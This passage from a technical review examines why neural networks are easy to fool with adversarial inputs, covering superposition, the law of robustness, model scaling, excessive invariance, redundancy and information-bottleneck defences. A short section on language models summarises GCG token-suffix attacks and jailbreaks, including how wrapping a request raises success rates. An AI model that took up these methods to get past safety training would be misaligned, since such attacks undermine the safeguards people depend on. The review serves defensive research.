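| widen it and keep every feature | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| narrow it and keep every feature | 400 | 25 | 4 |
| narrow it and keep only the needed features | 25 | 25 | 1 |

Under both views, dropping the 300 features should improve robustness. The views differ on widening the layer, which removes the interference but leaves 375 unneeded features that an attacker can use if the later weights respond to them. If narrowing the layer makes the network discard unneeded features, robustness should improve under both views, but if the network packs the same features more tightly, it would become easier to attack under the superposition view. Measuring only robust accuracy after narrowing a layer can't distinguish these cases.

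Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Attackers exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, which may be interference between features in a network with too few dimensions for them, and something else in a network with enough. The black-pixel network of Tanay and colleagues shows that superposition is not necessary, because the pixel's value has its own dimension in every hidden layer and overlaps with nothing, yet the network is easy to fool. In the two-feature example, the score x₁ + 20x₂ is just as fragile when x₁ and x₂ each have their own neuron.

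Gorton and Lewis argue that if superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, robustness will always involve a trade-off. Superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one with sparse activations, so a network without it must either represent less or be larger. They also think superposition could explain the results of the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, if adversarial perturbations contain interfering mixtures of useful features.

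Testing the causal claim in a real network would require reducing the overlaps between features while keeping the features and the layer's width the same. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) describes a method that comes close to this. It fine-tunes language models so that their activations are sparse combinations of nearly perpendicular features, without losing performance on the fine-tuning task. It is not yet known whether the resulting models are also harder to attack.

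## The view that robust networks need more capacity and information

Stevinson and colleagues found that widening the last layer of an image classifier did almost nothing to stop attacks, but the network as a whole may still be too small. Robust image classifiers tend to be very large. One possible reason, based on a 2021 theorem, is that fitting noisy data smoothly takes far more parameters (weights and other trained numbers) than just fitting it. Other researchers have found that networks that ignore too much of their input fail in a different way. They have also found that wide networks hold the same information many times over, and this redundancy might protect them. If so, stripping a network down to what the task needs could make it less robust.

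### Why a smooth fit takes many parameters

A function's Lipschitz constant, L, is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a classifier chooses the class by the sign of its score, and the score for some input is 1. An attacker must then move the input by at least 1/L to bring the score to 0, so a small enough L guarantees robustness.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a small network cannot have a small L if it fits noisy data too well. Let the network have p parameters and let the training set consist of n points with d numbers each. If the network fits the labels more closely than their noise should allow, then with high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms,

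L ≥ √(nd/p)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, which gives the following limits. Distances are scaled so that a typical input has length 1.

| Parameters | Smallest possible L | Largest distance that L can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (one per image) | 55 | 0.018 |
| 1 million | 12 | 0.08 |
| 10 million | 4 | 0.26 |
| 154 million (n × d) | 1 | 1 |

Classically, about one parameter per training point is enough to fit the labels. A smooth fit takes d times as many.

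To prove the law, Bubeck and Sellke start with a fixed function and random labels of 1 and −1. In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it cannot be close to 1 on many inputs and close to −1 on many others. The probability that it fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can compute roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L². Solving for L gives the law.

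The limit is close to the best possible. With n(d + 1) parameters, a function can store every training image with its label and place a smooth bump at each image. If the images lie far enough apart, the function's Lipschitz constant is about 1.

The law assumes that the labels are noisy and that the network fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a designer can avoid the law's conclusion by stopping training before that happens. This is consistent with Nakkiran's experiment, in which a network became fragile only by memorising wrong labels.

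The law also requires weights of moderate size, because three-layer networks with enormous weights can violate it, as Bubeck and Sellke showed by constructing some. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that two-layer networks with ReLU or another piecewise-linear activation function obey the law whatever the size of their weights, though the bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

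Each ReLU neuron switches on along a flat boundary in the input space, where the network's output has a kink. The bound in Shmalo's proof depends on the number of distinct boundaries, so a layer of 1,000 neurons made up of ten copies each of 100 neurons has the same limit as a layer of those 100 alone. Extra neurons can make a fit smoother only if they add new boundaries.

The most doubtful assumption is isoperimetry, the property that smooth functions of the input are nearly constant. Gaussian data have it, and so do points spread evenly over a sphere, but it is an open question whether photographs do. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) contains a bound that holds for any bounded data and networks of any size, but it is only of order n^(1/d), which is too weak to rule out much for CIFAR-10, where it is about 1.004.

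Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law still holds for photographs if d is the number of dimensions in which the photographs actually vary. Haldar and colleagues estimated that CIFAR-10 images vary locally in 9 to 32 dimensions. With those figures, n × d falls from 154 million to between 450,000 and 1.6 million, and most modern image classifiers have more parameters than that.

### Why smoothness is not robust accuracy

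A classifier with a large Lipschitz constant is not necessarily easy to attack. The constant grows with the scale of the scores, which does not affect the predicted class. It also depends on the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, and that slope may occur far from any photograph.

The law also does not imply that small networks must fail at the usual budgets. A CIFAR-10 image is roughly 14 units long once its average brightness is subtracted, so the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is about 0.036 on the law's scale. An L of 28 would guarantee safety at that distance, and the law does not rule out an L that low for a network with 200,000 parameters. The constants left out of the formula only loosen it. Ordinary networks with many millions of parameters have a robust accuracy near zero at this budget, so a shortage of parameters, as the law measures it, cannot explain their vulnerability.

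Conversely, a network can be smooth and still predict new data poorly. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that shows how. Suppose the labels have a noise variance of 0.25, and the network has a Lipschitz constant of 4 and a mean squared training error of 0.01. An attack that moves each input by 0.05 can then raise the training error to at most (0.1 + 4 × 0.05)² = 0.09. But the error on new inputs is at least 0.25 even without an attack, because no network can predict the noise. Bubeck and Sellke describe the link between their law and robust accuracy on new data as an open problem.

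von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace L with something closer to robustness: the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different answer. Under similar assumptions, they prove that a classifier which fits noisy data too well has an average distance of at most about √(p/nd), up to constants. These are the distances in the last column of the CIFAR-10 table, now as limits on what the classifier can achieve, whatever the scale of its scores.

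They also trained networks of different widths until each fitted at least 99% of its training images, and used attacks to estimate the average distance. This distance grew with width on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, which supports the law's direction. However, the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks classified only about half of the test images correctly, and the average distance can be large even when many inputs lie very close to the boundary.

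### Larger image classifiers

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained networks of increasing size on MNIST and noticed that size affected robustness. Bubeck and Sellke read the results as showing that robust accuracy jumped from about 10%, no better than guessing, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million. With 60,000 images and an assumed 15 to 150 effective dimensions, their law gives between 1 and 9 million parameters, which is the right order of magnitude.

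Bubeck and Sellke suggested that good robust networks for ImageNet might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the largest robustly trained ones had at most about a billion. They call this comparison highly speculative, and it depends heavily on the effective dimension assumed for ImageNet. One estimate they cite puts that dimension at about 40, which would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters.

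Even networks below that figure now do fairly well. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and their accuracy under AutoAttack at the standard maximum-norm budget of 4/255.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
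| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The two largest networks are clearly the most robust, but the networks also differ in design, and ResNet-101 had a shorter and simpler training schedule than the others.

Bartoldson and colleagues isolated the effect of size more carefully. They trained eight versions of one CIFAR-10 design, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million artificial images, and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

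loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the results. (B and E also depend on how realistic the artificial images are.) A larger network shrinks only the first term. For the best result from ten times the computation, a designer should make the network about 3.0 times larger and the training set about 3.3 times larger.

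A network can therefore be too large for the amount of computation used to train it. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.59%. Their best network, which was larger and trained for longer, reached 73.71%.

Their formula also predicts that scaling will stop helping at a robust accuracy of about 90%, close to their estimate of human performance on the attacked images. Reaching that accuracy would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. Progress since then has been slow. The best network in Bunzel's 2026 survey has the same basic design as their best one, and its robust accuracy is only 1.6 points higher.

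Bunzel also compared robust networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture. On clean images, the robust ones were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The gap could arise because robustness takes up capacity that the network would otherwise use for accuracy, or because robust networks have to give up useful non-robust features, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where more capacity would not help.

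Larger networks also seem to withstand cruder disturbances better. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image classifiers on pictures with geometric masks, added objects, changes of style and other visible alterations. On average, ten times as many parameters lowered the rate of successful attacks by 13.4 percentage points, while ten times as much training data lowered it by 3.2. The study is weak evidence about adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the larger networks also tended to have more training data and none of the attacks searches for the worst possible small change.

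### Larger language models

Language models can be tested over a much wider range of sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters to classify texts, for example as spam or ordinary email. Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to choose ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to append to the text.

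Without a defence, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded against the smallest model of the Pythia family almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

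Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total. They were also more robust when the attacker inserted the tokens shortly before the end of the text, a position the training attacks had never used. No model was reliably robust when the tokens came at the beginning.

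Attackers still had the advantage at every model size, because when the defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling theirs. But larger models took more computation to attack after the same relative amount of training, and Howe and colleagues think that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this continues.

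Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data and estimated how much adversarial training compute is needed to bring the attack success rate below 10%. This compute grows as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent 0.42 to 0.78), so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about four times as much. The compute for the original training grows faster, so the defence requires a smaller fraction of it as models grow.

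In an attack called a jailbreak, a user tries to get a chat model to answer a request it should refuse. The user can change the text without limit, so no perturbation budget applies. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reports that jailbreaks succeeded much less often against the larger of twelve models. But wrapping the request in other text multiplied the odds of success by 5.7 to 18.1, and by roughly as much for large models as for small ones. At the average multiplier for its size, a large model that answers 3% of requests it should refuse when they are plain would answer about 19% when they are wrapped.

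The effect of model size also depends on the kind of attack. In *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters gave strong protection against GCG, which needs a lot of computation, but hardly any against JailBroken, which needs little. Comparisons between model families are even less clear. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success across seven models, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and 30.8% of the time against a Llama model with 3 billion. Chat models also differ in their safety training, which may explain more of the variation than size does.

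*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) makes a controlled comparison of defences in a synthetic model of in-context learning, where a network infers a task from examples in its input. For the same drop in ordinary performance, enlarging the network reduced the harm from attacks more than adversarial training, data augmentation or strong regularisation did. The larger network also needed more compute to run.

### Networks that ignore too much

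Jacobsen and colleagues found that their networks kept the same answer when an input was changed so that a different answer became correct. They call this failure excessive invariance and attribute it partly to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Once a network can classify every training image from a few features, this loss does little to make it use any others.

Attempts to make a network less sensitive can make this problem worse. Suppose the correct label is the sign of x₁, and natural inputs (x₁, x₂) are either (0.3, 1) or (−0.3, −1). A classifier that uses only x₁ and one that uses only x₂ both label every natural input correctly. Now suppose an attacker can change either number by up to 0.5.

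| Classifier | Measured robust accuracy | Answer to (−0.1, 1), whose correct label is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| reads x₁ | 0% | −1 (right) |
| reads x₂ | 100% | 1 (wrong) |

The first classifier labels every possible input correctly. It scores 0% because the attacker can lower x₁ from 0.3 to −0.1, which changes the correct label, while the benchmark still uses the original one. The second classifier gets a perfect score by ignoring x₁, the only number that determines the correct label.

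Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that excessive invariance arises when a dataset contains overly robust features such as x₂ in this example, which predict the label but stay the same under changes that alter it. They also found excessive invariance in real defences. Some of the networks they attacked had been mathematically proven to keep their answers under any change within the budget. The researchers made changes within that budget that, according to human labellers, moved the image into a different class, so the networks' unchanged answers were now wrong.

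*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained to resist small changes are more vulnerable than undefended networks to invariance attacks, which alter an input enough to change its correct label but leave the network's prediction the same.

Attacks within the standard CIFAR-10 budget can change an image enough to obscure the labelled object. In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, where GPT-4 and three people classified images, 727 of the 2,629 attacked images that fooled their best network no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. A network that kept the original label on these images would score higher on the benchmark but agree less with people.

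Robust networks also disagree with people in ways that a norm does not capture. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of their four robust classifiers gave different answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the two. Each classifier agreed with the human choice about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because exactly one of the two classifiers matches any given choice. Another 17 robust networks, which played no part in creating the pictures, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

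These results count against Wang, Gao and Qi's claim that a classifier lacking some needed features is robust but inaccurate. It counts as robust only because their definition of robustness excludes every change to the input that alters the correct label. The classifier may also be accurate. Suppose the label is the sign of x₁ + x₂, and in natural inputs both numbers are 1 or both are −1. A classifier that uses only x₁ makes no mistakes on these inputs, but if an attacker lowers x₂ from 1 to −1.5, the correct label changes and the classifier's output does not. A designer who wants to remove surplus information therefore needs to know more than which features are needed to predict the training labels.

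### Copies inside a network

Wide networks contain much duplicated information. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, examined the last hidden layer of several image classifiers. Above a critical width, the neurons tend to split into groups that carry identical information and differ only by independent noise. The number of groups grows in proportion to the width. The groups appear only if training includes regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, and continues until the network makes no errors on the training set.

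*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes finding the groups of neurons in DenseNet40 networks trained on CIFAR-10 by measuring how well random subsets of neurons from the last hidden layer performed. These networks can fit all the training images once that layer has more than about 350 neurons. In wider layers, a large enough random subset acts as a clone of a complete smaller representation, and the full network averages over the clones. If a clone takes 350 neurons, a layer of 1,400 holds four, and averaging them halves the noise.

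This makes wide networks more accurate on new images. Whether it also makes them more robust depends on what an attacker exploits. Suppose an attacker who moves the input by one unit can shift a clone's output by 1 through features that all the clones share, and by 3 through errors unique to that clone. If the input directions for the shared features and for each clone's errors are all perpendicular, the best attack on a single clone shifts its output by √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2. For the average of nine clones, the individual errors contribute 3/√9 = 1, and the best attack shifts the output by about 1.4. With 100 clones the shift is about 1.04, and no number of clones brings it below 1.

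Duplication of this kind would therefore help against attacks that exploit the flaws of a single network, as Nakkiran's did, but not against attacks on features that every clone uses. Doimo and colleagues studied generalisation rather than attacks, so their results don't show how much averaging reduces a real network's vulnerability.

The amount of duplication also varies between layers. *Shannon observables* (2025) introduces two measures practical for large networks. The degree of redundancy is roughly the average number of neurons that each hold a given piece of information on their own, and the degree of vulnerability is roughly the average number whose individual removal would destroy it. Three neurons that all carry the label have a redundancy of 3 and a vulnerability of 0. If the label is x₁ XOR x₂, a layer with one neuron carrying x₁ and another carrying x₂ has a redundancy of 0 and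 a vulnerability of 2, because neither neuron is informative alone and both are necessary.

In a trained classifier with three hidden layers of equal size, the first layer had less redundancy than either of the later two in every run. Vulnerability tended to be higher where redundancy was lower, but vulnerability here concerns the loss of a neuron. An adversarial attack changes the neurons' inputs without removing any neurons.

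Taking the median of identical neurons protects against tampering with fewer than half of them, but not against a change to the input they share. Suppose that seven neurons all compute the score x₁ + 20x₂ from the earlier two-feature example, and that the network uses the median of their outputs. For the input (1, 0.1), each neuron outputs 3. If someone sets three of the outputs to −100, the median is still 3, while the average falls to about −41. But an attacker who lowers x₂ from 0.1 to −0.1 changes all seven outputs from 3 to −1, so the median also becomes −1.

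Copies in the input offer more protection, because the attacker has to change them separately. The table returns to the earlier example of an input made up entirely of copies of the label, now with 101 copies. It shows the size a change must reach or just exceed to reverse the answer under three decision rules. The last column assumes no limit on how much a single number can change.

| Decision rule | Maximum norm | ℓ2 | Numbers changed (ℓ0) |
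|---|---|---|---|
| read one copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| average all copies | 1 | 10.0 | 1 |
| take the median | 1 | 7.1 | 51 |

Averaging works best against an ℓ2 attacker, and the median works best against an attacker who can change only a few numbers. Neither helps under the maximum norm, because the attacker can shift every copy as far as it could shift one. Raj's proposal to compare transcripts from separate frequency bands relies on copies in the input, so it could detect an attack confined to some of the bands but not one that produces the same wrong words in all of them.

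## Does limiting the information in a hidden layer stop attacks?

Copies of needed information can make a network harder to attack, so a fair test of the surplus-information view has to target information the task does not need. Since 2016, researchers have tested this most directly by training networks with a penalty on how much information a hidden layer carries about the input, then attacking them. Some of the early networks seemed to resist attacks better than adversarially trained ones, but most of that robustness disappeared under stronger attacks.

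### The information bottleneck objective

Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed the information bottleneck in 1999, long before anyone used it as a defence. For an input X with label Y, training looks for a representation Z that maximises

I(Z;Y) − β · I(Z;X)

The weight β sets the penalty for each bit that Z carries about the input. The earlier XOR example, in which the third of three fair bits is irrelevant, shows the effect at β = 0.1.

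| Representation | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;X) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂, x₃) | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.7 |
| (x₁, x₂) | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.8 |
| x₁ XOR x₂ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.9 |
| a constant | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

The minimal sufficient representation is optimal for every β between 0 and 1. When β is above 1, the penalty for each bit is larger than the most that bit can add to the objective, so the best representation is a constant.

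Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for photographs. In a network without randomness, I(Z;X) is either constant or infinite (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025, *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*), so training would have nothing to reduce.

### A noisy layer with a penalty

*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) avoids both problems by adding noise to one layer and penalising an upper bound on the information instead of the information itself.

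The first part of their network, the encoder, turns an image into a list of means μ and a list of standard deviations σ. The network then draws each number in the representation at random from a Gaussian distribution with that mean and standard deviation. A simple decoder, in most cases logistic regression, predicts the class from the result. The loss for one image is

−log q(y|z) + β · KL

where q(y|z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct class. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the image's Gaussian lies from a fixed one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each number in the representation contributes

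½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every image, the penalty is zero and the layer carries only noise. Moving the mean to 2 raises the penalty to 2 natural units, or 2.9 bits. If the encoder also cuts σ to 0.1, so that the decoder can recover the mean more precisely, the penalty rises to 5.5 bits. Averaged over all images, the penalty is never smaller than I(Z;X), so a low average penalty guarantees that the layer carries little information about the image.

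Alemi and colleagues expected limiting the information to help against attacks because the noise should mask a small disturbance. That works only if a small change to the image produces a small change in μ. The penalty does not ensure this because training calculates it only on natural images, so, like entropy, it does not reflect how the network responds to inputs outside the data distribution.

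### The early results

On MNIST, the bottleneck network misclassified 1.13% of test digits, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The best settings let through roughly 10 to 100 bits per image. The Carlini–Wagner attack reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks to 0%, while bottleneck networks did significantly better over a broad range of β. However, Alemi and colleagues also found surprising robustness when β was practically zero, which compression can't explain. They attribute it to the mathematical form of the noisy layer and decoder.

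For ImageNet, the researchers attached a bottleneck to the last hidden layer of an already trained classifier. With the information penalty set to β = 0.01, the bottleneck let through about 45 bits per image and the network reached 80.12% accuracy. With no penalty, it let through more than 10,000 bits and accuracy was 78.87%. The researchers then tried to make the network label 30 images "soccer ball". They succeeded with all 30 against ordinary networks and with 17 against the bottleneck network. The changes to the images were on average 6.7 times as large for the bottleneck network as for a network that used the same features without a bottleneck.

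But in the other 13 cases, the bottleneck network still gave a wrong answer, though not "soccer ball". The size of the changes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a better search may find smaller changes.

Fischer then proposed a more selective penalty in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020). Because Z depends on the label only through the input, the information it carries splits into two parts:

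I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y)

The last term is the information Z gives about the input once the label is known. It equals the surplus R when the layer is sufficient and noiseless and the input determines the label. In the first row of the XOR table, the split is 3 = 1 + 2. This method therefore penalises almost exactly the quantity that, on the redundancy view, causes adversarial vulnerability.

In practice, one Gaussian per class replaces the fixed Gaussian, and the network learns each class's mean. In the simplest version, all the standard deviations are 1, and the average penalty is half the squared distance between an image's mean and its class's mean. If every cat image has a mean of 4, the penalty for each is 8 nats with the fixed Gaussian and zero with a cat Gaussian whose learned mean is also 4. The weight on the penalty is e^(−ρ), so lowering ρ from 5 to 1 raises the weight from 0.007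 to 0.37 and strengthens the compression.

Fischer and Alemi (2020), in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, trained 25 bottleneck networks on CIFAR-10 without using any attacked images. Those with the strongest compression failed to learn. The rest had clean accuracy between 93.9% and 95.1%, compared with 87.3% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Under a 20-step PGD attack in the maximum norm, which Mądry's network was trained to resist, many of the bottleneck networks were more accurate than it was. Under an ℓ2 attack, they scored above 80%, while Mądry's network scored 45.7%. Fischer's original paper reported a similar advantage for a network with 97.51% clean accuracy. If these figures were right, compression would have nearly eliminated the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

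Two details should have raised doubts. An ordinary network with no defence scored 66% under the ℓ2 attack, also well above the adversarially trained one. Fischer and Alemi concluded that adversarial training does not carry over to new kinds of attack, but the attack more likely worked badly on the undefended network. The results depended on leaving out batch normalisation, a routine step that rescales activations during training. With it, bottleneck networks of the same design rarely exceeded 10% under the maximum-norm attack, although stronger compression still gave higher scores.

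### Stronger attacks

Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) retested both methods in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. Alemi had helped develop both methods.

They first repeated the MNIST experiment with the fast gradient sign method and again found large gains. But some networks were still well over 10% accurate when the attacker could change every pixel by 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so such an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, and no classifier can do better than guessing, which is about 10% accurate. So the gradients were evidently not leading to the best attacks.

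The researchers then ran PGD with a budget of 0.2 and restarted it from many random points. Robust accuracy fell towards zero as the number of restarts grew. If a single run has a 10% chance of fooling the network on a given image, the chance that 50 runs all fail is only 0.5%. Mądry and colleagues had found that restarts make little difference against adversarially trained networks. With a budget of 0.1, the bottleneck networks looked less robust than the ordinary one after enough restarts.

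On CIFAR-10, a single run of 20-step PGD again overstated robustness. Even some ordinary networks beat the adversarially trained network's 45.8% accuracy under attack. Korshunova and colleagues then used a much stronger ensemble of attacks at the standard budget of 8/255. It combined AutoAttack's two versions of PGD with an attack that tries several wrong classes in turn, each with 5 or 10 restarts and 100 or 200 steps. Every ordinary network fell to 0%. The best bottleneck network kept 15.8%, but results varied widely between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. These figures exclude runs that never learned the task, most of which had the strongest compression.

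Gradient obfuscation explains most of the gap between the early results and the later ones. When the researchers plotted the loss around test images for their best bottleneck network, they found large flat areas, where the gradient gives an attacker almost no direction. Extreme confidence in a network's predictions can flatten the loss that PGD normally uses, as in the earlier example of rescaled scores. Both kinds of network had trained for 1,000 passes through the data, and the ordinary ones had no other restraint on overfitting, which may be why they looked robust too. The attack ensemble includes losses that compare the raw scores of two classes, and the gradients of these losses still give a direction when the probabilities are practically 0 or 1.

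Some of the remaining 15.8% may be due to the same problem, because even the ensemble relies on gradients. Korshunova and colleagues say their experiments are inconclusive about whether bottlenecks improve on an undefended network.

### Newer bottlenecks without adversarial training

Later methods have mostly repeated the early pattern of large gains against weak attacks. In *Adversarial Information Bottleneck*, Zhai and Zhang (2021) suspected that the added noise was the problem. They removed it, then trained a second network to estimate I(Z;X) and trained the classifier to lower that quantity. The table shows accuracy under the fast gradient sign method. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is a common way to reduce overfitting.

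| Training | MNIST, change of 0.1 per pixel | CIFAR-10, change of 0.05 per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 25.1% |
| Dropout | 36.1% | 46.5% |
| Alemi and colleagues' bottleneck | 16.4% | 38.7% |
| Zhai and Zhang's bottleneck | 72.1% | 41.8% |

On CIFAR-10, dropout did better than either bottleneck. Zhai and Zhang also found that robustness on MNIST rose with β until the layer began to lose information about the label, and then fell. The surplus view predicts this pattern. But the only other attacks they used were DeepFool and a targeted version of the gradient sign method, so obfuscation could have produced the pattern.

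Zha, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck*, applied the conditional penalty to networks whose neurons send all-or-nothing pulses over several time steps. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under seven-step PGD rose from 0.02% to 26.65%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.94% to 89.69%. Robust accuracy was only 16.09% when the network ran for eight time steps instead of four. A pulse has no usable derivative, so the attacker has to replace it with a smooth approximation. Athalye and colleagues describe non-differentiable steps as one form of obfuscation. Zha and colleagues report no test with AutoAttack or with an attack adapted to the defence.

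### Bottlenecks added to adversarial training

Adversarial training already produces fairly reliable gradients, so measured gains over it are easier to trust. They are also much smaller.

*IB-RAR* (Xu, Perin and Picek, 2023) adds two terms to the loss. One penalises dependence between the input and the hidden layers, and the other rewards dependence between those layers and the label. The paper uses a measure of statistical dependence that is easier to calculate than mutual information. It also switches off the 5% of channels in the last convolutional layer that depend least on the label.

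On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of a VGG16 network with standard adversarial training from 42.01% to 44.60% under 100-step PGD. For ResNet-18, the gain under 10-step PGD was only 0.34 percentage points. The average gain across all the networks and attacks in the main comparison was 2.66 points. That average includes at least one weak test, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 only from 75.05% to 74.09%.

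Xu and colleagues tried an adapted attack, in which PGD maximises their whole loss, including the added terms. It was no stronger than ordinary PGD against the adversarially trained network, unsurprisingly, since raising the added terms doesn't necessarily change the network's answer. Against a network trained without attacked images, it cut robust accuracy from 35.86% to 15.38%. But accuracy was higher, at 22.64%, when the adapted attack ran for 100 steps instead of 10. More steps should not make an attack weaker, so the true robust accuracy is probably below 15.38%.

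They also tested each part of the method separately on VGG16 without adversarial training.

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 89.99% | 0.10% |
| With the penalty on input information | 41.69% | 0.16% |
| With the reward for label information | 91.50% | 0.06% |
| With both | 92.03% | 12.39% |
| With both, and 5% of channels off | 91.50% | 35.86% |

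Penalising input information alone more than halved clean accuracy and did not improve robustness. The penalty applies to needed and surplus information alike, so this is a poor test of the surplus view, but it shows that carrying less information is not enough for robustness. The gain from the full method also depended on the network's design, with ResNet-18 reaching only 5.37%.

*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) gives AutoAttack results for several combined methods. TRADES is a version of adversarial training that also penalises differences between a network's answers to clean and attacked images. HBaR and InfoAT add bottleneck terms to the training. In the last three rows, a network also learns from a larger, adversarially trained network called the teacher.

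| Method | Uses a bottleneck? | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | no | 83.40% | 47.76% | 25.48% |
| TRADES | no | 83.51% | 49.75% | 24.94% |
| HBaR | yes | 85.07% | 49.75% | 25.25% |
| InfoAT | yes | 83.99% | 49.78% | 25.52% |
| RSLAD (teacher) | no | 83.40% | 51.49% | 28.39% |
| Bottleneck distillation (teacher) | yes | 83.62% | 51.78% | 29.04% |
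| Joint distillation (two teachers) | yes | 84.02% | 51.89% | 28.79% |

HBaR and InfoAT improve on plain adversarial training by about two points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on CIFAR-100. TRADES makes the same gain on CIFAR-10 without a bottleneck. Bottleneck distillation gains four points on CIFAR-10, but RSLAD, which also uses a robust teacher but has no bottleneck, gains 3.7. Differences of a few tenths of a point could easily come from the random starting weights.

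It is also doubtful whether bottleneck distillation limits information at all. Its "compression" term rewards the student for producing hidden features similar to the teacher's, and learned weights determine which layers are compared. When Takahashi and colleagues removed those weights, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.81% to 51.93%. The student's size had a much larger effect, with robust accuracy rising from 44.29% to 53.52% as the student grew from 1 million to 21 million parameters.

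Joint distillation adds a second teacher, trained only on clean images, and improves clean accuracy by less than a point. Takahashi and colleagues report no attacks adapted to the methods in the table. AutoAttack would probably detect ordinary gradient obfuscation, but a small real gain in robustness would look the same as a small remaining weakness in the attack.

### A failed method or a wrong hypothesis

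Bottleneck training is a poor defence on its own, and it adds little to adversarial training. But this doesn't prove that surplus information is harmless, because bottleneck training may not have removed it. Identifying one of a thousand ImageNet classes takes about 10 bits, while the bottleneck in Alemi and colleagues' best network carried about 45. The 45 bits are an upper bound, so the true difference may be smaller, but much of it could be surplus.

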